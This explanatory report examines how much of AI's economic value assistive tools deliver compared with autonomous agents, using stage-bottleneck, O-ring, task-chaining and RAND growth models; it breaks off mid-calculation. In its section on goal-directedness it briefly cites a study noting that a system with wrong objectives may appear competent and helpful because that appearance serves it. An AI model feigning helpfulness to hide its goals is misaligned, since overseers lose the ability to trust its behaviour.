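# Assistive AI tools and autonomous agents: how much of the benefit comes before autonomy

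## What assistive tools and autonomous agents are, and what the question asks

People use artificial intelligence (AI) at work in two broad ways. An assistive tool makes a person better or faster at a task that the person still does and is responsible for. For example, a program might suggest the next line of code as a programmer types. An autonomous agent receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out itself, with little or no human involvement. Economists, AI companies and safety researchers disagree about how much of AI's economic value depends on agents. If assistive tools can deliver most of it, companies and governments would lose little by going slowly on agents, which many safety researchers regard as the more dangerous technology. If tools deliver only a small part, or if using them leads to agents, going slowly would be expensive and perhaps unrealistic. The answer is also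 relevant to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to transforming effects on the economy and on research.

### Augmentation, partial automation and full automation

A study of software offers the most exact definitions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and modelled software production as a series of stages. In their model the useful work at each stage is

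*e* = *B* × *h*ₚ + min(*a*, *φ* × *h*ᵣ)

where *h*ₚ is the time a developer spends producing, *h*ᵣ is the time the developer spends reviewing what AI has produced, and *a* is the amount of AI output. Augmentation means that *B* is greater than 1, so AI raises the output of each hour of human effort. Partial automation means that AI produces the output, which is useful only after a person has reviewed it. The number *φ* gives the amount of AI output that one hour of review can clear, and the "min" means that anything beyond that amount counts for nothing. Full automation is the limit in which *φ* grows without bound and people use the output without reviewing it.

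Suppose a developer writes one unit of code an hour and so finishes eight in a working day. With a tool that sets *B* at 1.5, the developer finishes twelve. With an agent whose work the developer can check at four units an hour, the day's output rises to thirty-two, provided the agent supplies that many. Under full automation, output depends only on the agent, and the developer's eight hours are free for something else.

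Augmentation and partial automation are similar. Demirer and colleagues point out that if AI cost nothing to use, *B* and *φ* would play identical roles, since each multiplies an hour of human effort. In practice, the two differ in how much money they require for computing and how much time they require for writing instructions and reviewing. Full automation is more different, because human hours no longer limit the stage's output. How much a faster stage raises final output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A value below 1 means that both inputs are needed.

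The main products of recent years fall along this scale as follows. The dates are for software. The chat assistant's placement is an inference, because Demirer and colleagues leave chatbots out of their analysis.

| Product | What the AI does | What the person does | Place on the scale | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Suggests code as the developer types | Writes, accepting or rejecting suggestions | Augmentation | June 2022 |
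| Chat assistant | Answers questions and drafts text or code | Asks, reads, carries the answer into the work | Mostly augmentation; partial automation when it drafts | November 2022 |
| Synchronous agent | Edits files and runs tests while the user watches | Steers, approves, integrates the changes | Partial automation of writing; augmentation of later stages | Early 2025 |
| Asynchronous agent | Takes a task and returns a finished set of changes | Assigns the task, reviews the result | Partial automation, at times full | May 2025 |

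An autonomous agent does not necessarily automate a whole job. A typical asynchronous coding agent works alone for minutes or hours, then hands its changes to a developer, who decides whether to accept them. Much of the economic argument concerns what happens when people no longer do this review either.

### Autonomy is separate from capability and from generality

Autonomy is partly a matter of design, so products further down the table do not necessarily use better models, although they did arrive later. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, and they grade it by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the AI when needed, and the paper places products sold as "copilots" at this level. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with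 the agent. A consultant supplies preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver signs off on certain risky steps, and an observer can only monitor. To show that the levels do not depend on skill, they go through all five roles with the same model, tools and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the operator level, the AI suggests search terms to a user who is doing the research, while at the consultant level it draws up a research plan and carries it out, stopping to ask for guidance.

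Such gradings are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea machines. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, and a rising benchmark score is weak evidence of how much work people hand over.

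Some direct evidence on that comes from a single company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas a rise due purely to capability should have shown jumps. Anthropic concludes that users grant less autonomy than the models could handle. The user base was changing quickly over the same months, so the figure is suggestive at best, but it fits the view that users' trust and habits change at their own pace.

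Generality, the range of tasks a system can do, is another separate property. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, and AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. Forgoing autonomy therefore gives up different benefits from forgoing skill or generality.

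### Three cases that strain the definitions

When a user watches a coding agent work, the agent writes the code, but the user still performs the larger task of delivering a working feature and is responsible for the result. Claude Code by default requires manual approval of every action, which keeps it assistive. But Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not stopped paying attention. It therefore makes sense to classify each use of an agent rather than the product. An agent is an assistive tool with a high degree of partial automation when someone steers it as it works, and an autonomous agent when it is left alone until it returns a result.

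A car that drives while a human supervises looks similar but has quite different economics. On the car industry's scale, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt for AI agents in general, a Level 2 car combines several automated functions but the driver must remain engaged, while a Level 4 car needs no driver intervention under specified conditions. The Level 2 car does most of the physical work of driving, yet an hour of driving still takes an hour of supervision, so *φ* in the equation above is about 1. The driver may gain comfort, and perhaps safety, but saves no time. The supervised car is assistive because the driver is responsible for it, and nearly all of the labour saving is still to come. Assistance varies in value because checking is much faster than doing in some kinds of work and just as slow in others.

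The last case is a chatbot that calls tools, for instance to search the web or run code. The developer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", has settled on language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Read loosely, that covers much ordinary chatbot use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report that in a week of June 2026, 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT invoked an external tool, as did 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. They call tool use an imperfect proxy. When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the person who asked still reads the answer and decides what to do with it, so the chatbot is still working as an assistant. Conversely, a system that can do very little may be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues describe one that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without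 supervision.

### Two meanings of "agent"

In the economics of AI, an agent is usually a system that does the work itself. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) observes that economists have largely treated AI as a tool within production. It uses "agents" for systems that plan and execute complex tasks over long periods with little direct oversight. This usage separates agents from tools by whose labour the output requires.

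Writers on AI safety often use "agent" to mean a system that pursues goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) breaks agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to the system) and goal-directedness, and argues that dangerous agency requires all three. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome in the world to another, other things being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a model trained only to predict text as accurately as possible has no such preference. This sense of "agent" is close to an older one in economics, the rational agent who acts as though maximising utility, which adds to the confusion about the word.

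The two senses can come apart, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, give a way to measure the gap. They compare a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (full use of abilities − random)

A model with weak abilities scores 1 if it uses them fully, even if the result is poor. The researchers asked models to build towers from at most five blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Most models from spring 2025 and earlier scored below 1, so they were not fully using their abilities toward the goal. Often they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a longer task. More recent models may well score differently.

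A system's good work is also weak evidence about its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objectives may still look competent and helpful, because looking that way is useful to it. And a model with no goals of its own can become part of an agent if a user writes a program that repeatedly prompts the model for what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carries out the answers. An estimate of agents' economic value therefore does not settle how much goal-pursuit that value requires.

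### The thesis and its rival

The case that assistance takes the pressure off autonomy rests on three premises:

1. Assistive tools can deliver most of the benefit that AI has to offer.
2. People adopt those tools before autonomous agents work well.
3. What remains for autonomy to add is too small to drive anyone into risky deployment.

Aguirre (2023) defends something like the first premise in *Keep the Future Human*, arguing for powerful, trustworthy tools instead of AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than humans. The chapter *Engineering the future* argues that society can have all of the benefits without the risks if AI remains a human tool. But Aguirre is recommending a choice that governments would have to enforce, while the third premise is a prediction about incentives. If true, it would make enforcement easier.

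The rival thesis is that assistance leads to autonomy. On this view, tools bring in revenue, get users into the habit of working with AI, and show which steps people still do themselves, all of which makes agents the obvious next purchase. An investor at the venture firm Northzone, writing in Fortune (2026), asserts that a tool needing human supervision "simply cannot compete" with an autonomous system. Northzone has led funding rounds worth several hundred million dollars for such systems, so it has a financial interest in the claim, but the claim is also evidence of where some investors are putting their money.

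Someone can accept the first premise and still reject the third, because autonomy could add a lot of value even if tools provide most of the gain. Call the value of an economy without AI *N*, its value with the best assistive tools *T*, and its value with agents *A*. The first premise is about the tools' share of the gain, (*T* − *N*) ÷ (*A* − *N*), while the third is about the amount agents add, *A* − *T*. This amount is the marginal value of autonomy, the extra benefit from removing the person once the best available assistance is in use. If the three values are 100, 180 and 200, tools provide 80% of the gain and agents add 20. If they are 100, 900 and 1,100, tools still provide 80%, but agents add 200, twice the value of the whole economy without AI.

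### What "most of the benefit" and "before" can mean

"Benefit" can mean at least three things here, the narrowest of which is a firm's profit. A company that replaces twenty support workers with an agent counts the wages it saves as a gain. National output rises only to the extent that those workers produce something elsewhere or the company serves more customers. Human welfare also depends on what happens to the workers and on any risk the agents create for everyone else.

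Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the second reading. It compares the gross domestic product of a "Tool World" with that of an "Agent World" and assumes that the safety problems of agents have been solved. Sytsma calculates that, on average, giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times existing annual GDP. Someone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe from agents might think that avoiding it is worth more than that.

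The meaning of "benefit" matters because the premises rely on different ones. The first premise is most plausible when benefit means welfare with risk counted, because the danger of agents then reduces the benefit of autonomy. The third is about what companies will do, and companies respond mainly to profit and pay for only part of any harm. An argument that establishes the first premise for welfare and then applies it to corporate incentives uses "benefit" in two senses.

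"Before" is also ambiguous. Autocomplete reached programmers about three years ahead of the first widely used asynchronous agents. For general office work, the search company Perplexity's products give a rough timeline. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) dates the company's question-answering product to 2022, its browser assistant to 2025 and its general-purpose agent to 2026. In driving, supervised cars and driverless taxis are on the roads at the same time. A product can also launch before it works well, and people disagree about when agents work well partly because they define "agent" differently. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who meant something one could employ like an intern, judged agents to be about a decade away. Willison, who meant models that use tools in a loop, replied that coding agents were already here.

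By late 2026 that dispute is over for software, where agents are widely used. Johnston and colleagues report, for example, that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of the year. For programmers, the question is therefore partly about the past: how much benefit assistive tools had already delivered when agents arrived, and whether those tools slowed or sped up the adoption of agents. For most other occupations, the question is still largely about the future.

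## Why a remaining human step limits the gain

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and AI can help with eight of them. A tool that doubles the person's speed on those eight hours cuts them to four, so the job takes six hours and output per hour rises to 1.67 times its old level. An agent that takes over the eight hours entirely leaves two hours of work for the person, which raises output per hour to 5 times its old level. After that, a better agent can't shorten the job further unless it also automates those two hours.

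The gap between 1.67 and 5 is large because it compares a modest tool with a perfect agent. A tool that made the person ten times faster on the eight hours would cut the job to 2.8 hours, for 3.6 times the output. Agents also take up human time. If a person needs four hours to check the agent's eight hours of work, the agent saves no more time than the tool that doubled speed. If checking takes one hour, output rises to 3.3 times.

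Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used similar arithmetic in May 2026 when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Each person could then produce ten times as much. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this depends on demand. Lawyers whose work is 90% automated might serve many more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

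### A model of work in stages

Most work passes through several stages, and speeding up one of them helps only as far as the later ones can use its output. Demirer and colleagues model software in this way. Lines of code go into files, files into commits (bundles of related changes), commits into pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project), and pull requests into projects and finally releases. At every stage above the lowest, output is

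*y* = [*α* × *x*^ρ + (1 − *α*) × *e*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *x* is what the stage below supplies, *e* is the useful work done at this stage, and *α* sets their relative weight. Economists call this a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution", and σ is that elasticity. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can make up for scarce review. When σ is below 1, each needs the other, and as σ approaches zero, output depends only on whichever is scarcer.

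AI enters the model through *e*, which rises with *B* under augmentation and with *φ* under partial automation. In the model, a person spends all of their time at a given stage on either producing or reviewing, whichever yields more per hour.

Now let AI multiply the output of one stage by *A*, while the work done at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output grows by a factor of

[*θ* × *A*^ρ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/ρ)

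The number *θ* measures how heavily the stage relies on what comes from below: a 1% rise in *x* raises *y* by *θ*%. If AI automates the lower stage fully, *A* can grow without limit. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so *A*^ρ shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches

(1 − *θ*)^(σ/(σ − 1))

If σ = 0.25 and *θ* = 0.5, then ρ = −3. Doubling the lower stage multiplies output by (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21, a 21% increase. Making that stage unlimited multiplies output by 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, a 26% increase. Modest assistance therefore provides about four fifths of the maximum gain from automating the stage, and autonomy adds at most another five percentage points.

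That fraction is lower when the later stage relies more on the earlier one. With *θ* at 0.9, making the lower stage unlimited raises output to 2.15 times its original level, while doubling that stage raises output to 1.68 times, about 59% of the possible gain. σ matters even more, as these results for *θ* = 0.5 show.

| σ | Gain from doubling the lower stage | Gain from making it unlimited | Part of the possible gain that doubling captures |
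|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% | 6% |
| 1.00 | 41% | No limit | None to speak of |

Doubling is worth roughly the same in the lower three rows, and not much less in the top one. The share of the total gain that comes from going further varies much more, from almost none to all of it. Assistance therefore captures most of the benefit only if σ is low. Demirer and colleagues find that a σ of 0.25 best fits their data on coding tools, but they caution that their estimates may not carry over to other kinds of work.

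### Where the freed hours go

The ten-hour job and the model of stages lead to very different results because they rest on different assumptions about the person's freed time. In the ten-hour job, someone relieved of eight hours of work spends them on the human part of further jobs, and so finishes five jobs in the time that one used to take. The formula for stages holds the effort at later stages fixed. If one person did the eight hours and a colleague who was already busy all day did the last two, speeding up the eight hours would produce no extra finished jobs.

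Demirer and colleagues hold effort at each stage fixed, although they accept that developers shift theirs toward the bottleneck. They call this a significant simplification, made because the full problem has no neat solution. The problem is easy to solve with only two stages, however. Suppose a person divides the day evenly between two equally weighted stages, with σ at 0.25 as before. If the person can shift time freely, doubling speed at the earlier stage raises output by 35%, while automating that stage raises it by 152%, so the tool delivers less than a quarter of the gain from automation. Assistance delivers four fifths of that gain only where the freed hours have no use at the later stage, for instance because the review needs a specialist or another department's approval.

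Which assumption is more realistic depends on the period. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, can assume either that workers move without friction to tasks that AI cannot yet do or that they do not move at all. Free movement is the default, and the model's documentation describes the alternative as extremely conservative. That description seems fair for a whole economy over decades, since people retrain and new workers choose different careers. No movement may be the more realistic assumption for one company in the year after it buys a coding tool.

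Output remains capped under both assumptions. Even if freed time can move between stages, the person in the two-stage example can never produce more than 2.52 times the original output while one stage still needs human hours. The added value of autonomy therefore depends heavily on whether any human step remains. Automating a single stage may add little beyond the gain from assistance, especially when the person can't use the freed time on other stages. Automating every stage removes the limit set by human hours, though computing power, materials and demand still limit output.

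### Weak links

Economists call a stage that holds back the rest a weak link. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) defines the idea using the same elasticity. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. In the paper's simplest example, if every task but one had infinite output, the economy would produce only as much as that one task allowed.

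The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, as Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). His rule of thumb is that fully automating tasks that account for a share *s* of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *s*). For a share of 80%, that is 5 times, the same as in the ten-hour job. The formula for stages gives the same rule when σ is 0.5.

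A motor factory shows the same effect in physical work. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot took over the soldering of motor cables, and the output of that stage rose by an estimated 81% to 99%. But the stage had taken only about five of the 53 minutes needed to make each motor, so the estimated rise in overall production was about 5%. Eliminating the stage altogether would have raised production by about 11%, so nearly doubling its speed achieved almost half of that gain.

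Automation still matters over long periods despite weak links. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if American businesses had continued to use machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, while the machines kept improving at their historical rate. They find that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, because when the set of automated tasks is fixed, the other tasks soon limit the gain from better machines. The figure is preliminary and relies partly on an AI research tool to identify which tasks had been automated in which year.

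The same reasoning applies to AI that automates everything. A 2019 chapter on AI and growth by Aghion, Jones and Jones also stresses bottlenecks. But as Jones and Tonetti summarise it, the chapter allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. An AI that is superhuman only at software may do little for growth while other tasks hold the economy back, but someone could still use it to attack the financial system.

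### O-ring automation

Quality can create bottlenecks too. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a product has value only when every step goes right, the chance of success is the success rates of all the steps multiplied together. A team that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time, while a team at 95% per step succeeds only about 60% of the time.

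*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to machines that take over part of a job. In its model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among tasks whose qualities multiply to give output, and a machine can do any task at a set quality. Suppose a job has four tasks, and the worker spends two hours on each and does each at quality 1. If machines take over two of the tasks at quality 1, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others. The model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, so the quality of those two tasks doubles, and output goes from 1 to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2, or 4. Even if the machines were only half as good as the worker, output would be no lower than before. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and Imas explains it with the model's equations in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

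In the same example, if a machine takes over a third task at quality 1, the worker can spend all eight hours on the last task and do it at quality 4, so output stays at 4. If a machine takes over that task as well, output falls to 1. The last machine has to match what a person can do in a full day, which is a much higher standard than what the person did in two hours. Full automation can thus lower the quality of each unit, but it also removes the limit on quantity, because the company no longer needs the worker and can run as many copies of the machine as it can sell output from. The model probably overstates the quality of the human's work, since the eighth hour spent on a task seldom improves it as much as the first.

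Companies also have more reason to automate the last task than the earlier ones. Imas compares spending $10 million to automate one of a job's 20 human tasks with spending the same amount to automate the only human task left. Only the second investment lets the company do without the worker. Similarly, Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate tasks in bundles, because automating one task changes the return to automating others. Adoption can then come in jumps even if the machines improve smoothly.

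### Unbroken chains of steps

So far each stage has needed its own human effort. Agents can also save time by passing work from one step to the next without a person checking in between. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study a company that assigns each step of a process to a person or to AI. AI succeeds at a step with some probability, and a person keeps prompting and checking until it does. When AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the final result. The expected human time for such a chain is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds. (The paper calls a checked AI step "augmented", which corresponds to partial automation as defined earlier.)

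Suppose a job has five steps that take an hour each by hand, and AI succeeds at each 95% of the time. Prompting and checking take half an hour per attempt, whether the attempt covers one step or the whole job, and failed attempts are repeated. If a person checks every step, the job takes about 2.6 hours of human time instead of five. With one check at the end, it takes about 40 minutes. But if AI succeeds at each step only 60% of the time, checking every step takes 4.2 hours and checking only at the end takes 6.4, longer than doing the job by hand. In this model, the extra value of leaving an agent alone depends heavily on its reliability.

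A long chain can even take in steps that AI does badly. The paper gives an example with three steps:

| Step | Human time by hand | Human time per AI attempt | AI success rate | Cheapest choice on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Final | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the best method for each step separately takes 35.4 units of human time. Giving all three steps to AI and checking once takes 15.6, even though AI usually fails at the middle step. If a person did the middle step, a single check could no longer cover all three, and the time-consuming first step would need either human work or its own check.

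The order of steps matters for the same reason. In the paper's example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly, with costs close to those above. If the steps alternate, the company does best to use no AI, and the work costs 28 units. The cost falls to about 24 if the two steps AI does better are next to each other, because AI can then do both with a single check. An earlier version of the paper contrasts lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can give much of the preparation to AI in one block, but a tutor does similar work in short bursts between exchanges with a student. That version suggests AI might eventually enter tutoring by taking over the whole process.

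Better AI may therefore have little effect for a while and then a sudden one. In the four-step example, raising the success rate on the easier steps from 50% to 60% changes nothing, but at just over 61% the company hands both over at once.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues test the theory using data on which tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude and on the order of tasks in occupations and business processes. Steps done by AI cluster more than chance would produce. Similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also does the neighbouring steps, which makes it less likely that the clusters arise only because neighbouring steps are alike. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where these steps are more scattered use AI less. A language model supplied the order of tasks for the occupations, but the results also hold for business processes that practitioners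 had put in order.

The weakest assumption is that a long chain takes no longer to check than its last step alone. The paper notes that chaining can still save time when each added step makes the check longer, provided the extra time is less than the step would otherwise take. In the five-step job, if the final check took five times as long because it had to cover all five steps, the chain would need 3.2 hours, longer than the job takes when each step is checked separately.

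*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, finds a similar pattern with a different cause. People often do one task partly because it makes them better at another. For example, gathering data helps them understand the later analysis. Automating the first few tasks in a group of such tasks adds little because workers keep doing some of them to stay skilled, but automating the rest adds more.

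### AI at later stages and redesigned work

Another objection is that AI will not stay at one stage. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the same improvement raises final output more the closer it is to the finished product. With σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.75, the values that fit their data best, doubling lines of code, with five stages to go, raises final output by 8%, while doubling pull requests, with two stages to go, raises it by 25%. Newer coding agents reach those later stages, so the bottleneck is moving.

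This objection supports the case for assistance as well as the case for agents. Tools that double the useful work at every stage double final output, whereas fully automating one stage in the two-stage example with fixed effort raises it by only 26%. Broad assistance can therefore be worth more than fully automating a single stage, and a comparison of tools with agents should include the number of stages each one reaches.

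Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for spreading innovation evenly over all tasks, when companies have strong reasons to direct it at bottlenecks. Coey also objects that the model has no separate category for digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce, and that it treats machines as replacing people within a task, although people often work with AI on a task. If AI makes people faster at the bottleneck, the limit on the gain rises even if no one is replaced. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

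Companies can also redesign the process. Demirer, Horton and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which a company can only choose where to use AI, from a long run, in which it can also redesign jobs. Broader jobs require workers with more skills, while narrower ones require more hand-offs between people. AI reduces the cost of both, so in their model, jobs could become either broader or narrower. The savings may be modest at first. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that when technology improves smoothly, moving the boundaries between jobs changes what people do much more than it reduces costs. Sudden reorganisations happen when the number of jobs changes or when standard interfaces make work easier to divide.

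A company can redesign the checking too. If people review one in ten of an agent's results, they can clear ten times as much output per hour. The human step remains, but the other nine results go out unchecked, and the company has to accept any errors in them.

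## Growth models of a tool economy and an agent economy

Bottlenecks limit how much AI can add to the output of a given workforce. Over decades, the size of the workforce matters too. A tool needs a person to use it, but a company with enough computer chips could run millions of agents. Economists use growth models to work out how such differences build up. The most direct comparison of a tool economy with an agent economy is Sytsma's, which RAND published in October 2025.

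### The RAND model

In the tool economy, annual output is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

where *K* is physical capital such as buildings and machines, *L* is the number of human workers, and *A* is the level of technology, meaning the stock of ideas that makes each worker more productive. In the agent economy, output is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × [*A* × (*L* + *ω* × *G*)]^0.65

where *G* is the number of agents and *ω* is the number of human workers that each agent can replace, between 1 and 10. Doubling total labour raises output by 57% at once, and by 100% after capital has doubled too. The human population grows by only 0.5% to 0.7% a year in both economies, but the number of agents can grow as fast as the stock of computing hardware, or faster.

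In the model, society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on that hardware. Its price falls by 15% a year, so by 2045 a dollar buys about 26 times as much computing as in 2025. Each unit of hardware supports between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents. At 0.01, an agent needs roughly as much computing as a human brain is thought to do in a working year, and at 0.00001 it needs a thousand times more. To represent agents that build or improve other agents, Sytsma also has the number of agents per unit of hardware rise as computing gets cheaper, starting between 2026 and 2030.

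AI also speeds up research, which raises *A*. In the tool economy, a researcher with AI does the work of 1.1 to 1.9 researchers. In the agent economy, agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. Technology improves in proportion to the total research effort, but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the two economies from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges each time.

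| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Based on the mean for 2045, tools provide only about 1% of the total gain from AI. But a few runs with explosive growth pull up the mean for agents. If the agent economy grew at the median rate of 4.6%, it would be about 1.65 times the size of the tool economy in 2045, instead of more than 3.5 times, and tools would still provide only about 4% of the gain.

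In most runs, the two economies look much the same for the first 10 to 15 years, and then the agent economy begins to pull ahead. Growth improves little when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they make up more than 90%, the agent economy's annual growth rate is at least 25 percentage points higher than the tool economy's by 2045. Sytsma concludes that using a few agents in research may capture only a fraction of the benefit. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using agents in research, because runs with many agent researchers probably also have many agents in production.

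The size of the gap depends most on the number of agents per unit of hardware, followed by hardware spending and agents' research skill. Sytsma classes the number of agents per unit of hardware and their research skill as highly speculative, with no direct evidence for the ranges used.

In about 2% of runs, the tool economy grows slightly faster, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. This happens when agents are few and not much more productive than people. It may also reflect the equation for research in the agent economy, which, as printed, gives human researchers no boost from tools. An economy that could use both tools and agents would have little reason to grow more slowly than one with only tools.

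### The price of restraint

Sytsma puts the price of forgoing agents at 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP. The calculation adds up each economy's output from 2025 to 2045, discounting future output by 8% a year. The price depends on the risk aversion of the planner choosing between the two economies. A planner who cares little about risk would require another 23% of the tool economy's output to forgo agents, or 2.8 times GDP. A very risk-averse planner would require only 10%, or 1.2 times GDP, because such a planner gives little weight to the few runs with enormous growth.

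These amounts are small compared with a gap of more than 3.5 times in 2045 because the gap opens late and, at a discount rate of 8%, a dollar of output in 2045 is worth only 21 cents today. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the required benefits would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

Sytsma also estimates that bringing the agents' takeoff forward by one year would be worth about 60% of GDP, or about 5% for each month. The middle 90% of runs range from 20% to 380%. On the 60% estimate, a two-year delay would cost as much as the most risk-averse planner would pay to avoid agents altogether.

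The 60% estimate for an earlier takeoff is probably too high, because the calculation brings all growth from just before takeoff forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without AI. The same calculation for an economy with no AI, growing at 1.8% a year, gives about 18% of GDP, so nearly a third of the 60% doesn't come from agents.

### Giving tools to the other workers

Sytsma's two economies differ in more than autonomy. The tool economy has specialised AI, while the agent economy has AI that matches or exceeds people at work in general. Some of the gap therefore comes from capability and generality, and powerful general-purpose AI that worked only as an assistant might close part of it.

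The tool economy also limits AI's direct help to researchers, who make up 0.5% of the workforce in 2025. Everyone else benefits only when research produces new ideas. Yet Sytsma bases the size of the researchers' boost on findings that AI raises productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of occupations.

Suppose instead that tools also make production workers 30% more productive. Output immediately rises by a factor of 1.3^0.65, or about 19%, and the gain reaches 30% once capital has fully adjusted. The average results for 2045 change as follows.

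| | RAND's result | With the boost, before capital adjusts | With the boost, after capital adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool economy's output, relative to no AI | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Agent economy's output, relative to the tool economy | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Part of the gap closed | – | 7% | 12% |

If the agent economy grew at its median rate, the same boost would close between 28% and 45% of the gap. The boost does better still on Sytsma's measure of how much extra output planners require to accept restraint, because its benefits can come early. If the full 30% arrived in 2025, it would add about 22% to the tool economy's discounted output, enough for every planner in the study except the least risk-averse, who requires 23%. If the boost built up evenly over ten years, it would add about 13%, enough only for the most risk-averse planner.

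These comparisons give the tools only to the tool economy, but people in the agent economy could use them too. Suppose agents supply as much labour as the whole human workforce, and capital stays fixed. Without the tools, adding agents raises output from 1 to 1.57. With the tools, adding agents raises it from 1.19 to 1.72. The tools now provide about a quarter of the total gain, but they only slightly reduce what agents add, from 0.57 to 0.53.

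The model also assumes that a researcher who uses tools never counts as more than 1.9 researchers, however good the tools become. Tools that made each researcher ten times as productive would have the same effect on research in the model as giving each one nine agents of human ability. The agent economy's advantage in research therefore comes from assuming that the number of agents can grow far more than the power of tools.

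### Assistance and automation with the same cost savings

A newer model gives AI to ordinary workers and lets the user choose how much of its use assists people and how much replaces them. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, calculate the effects of AI up to 2030. In their middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks by then, people use it for 40% of the work on those tasks, and it raises productivity there by about 57% (0.45 in logarithms). Labour receives 60% of national income, so the rise in overall productivity is roughly

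0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

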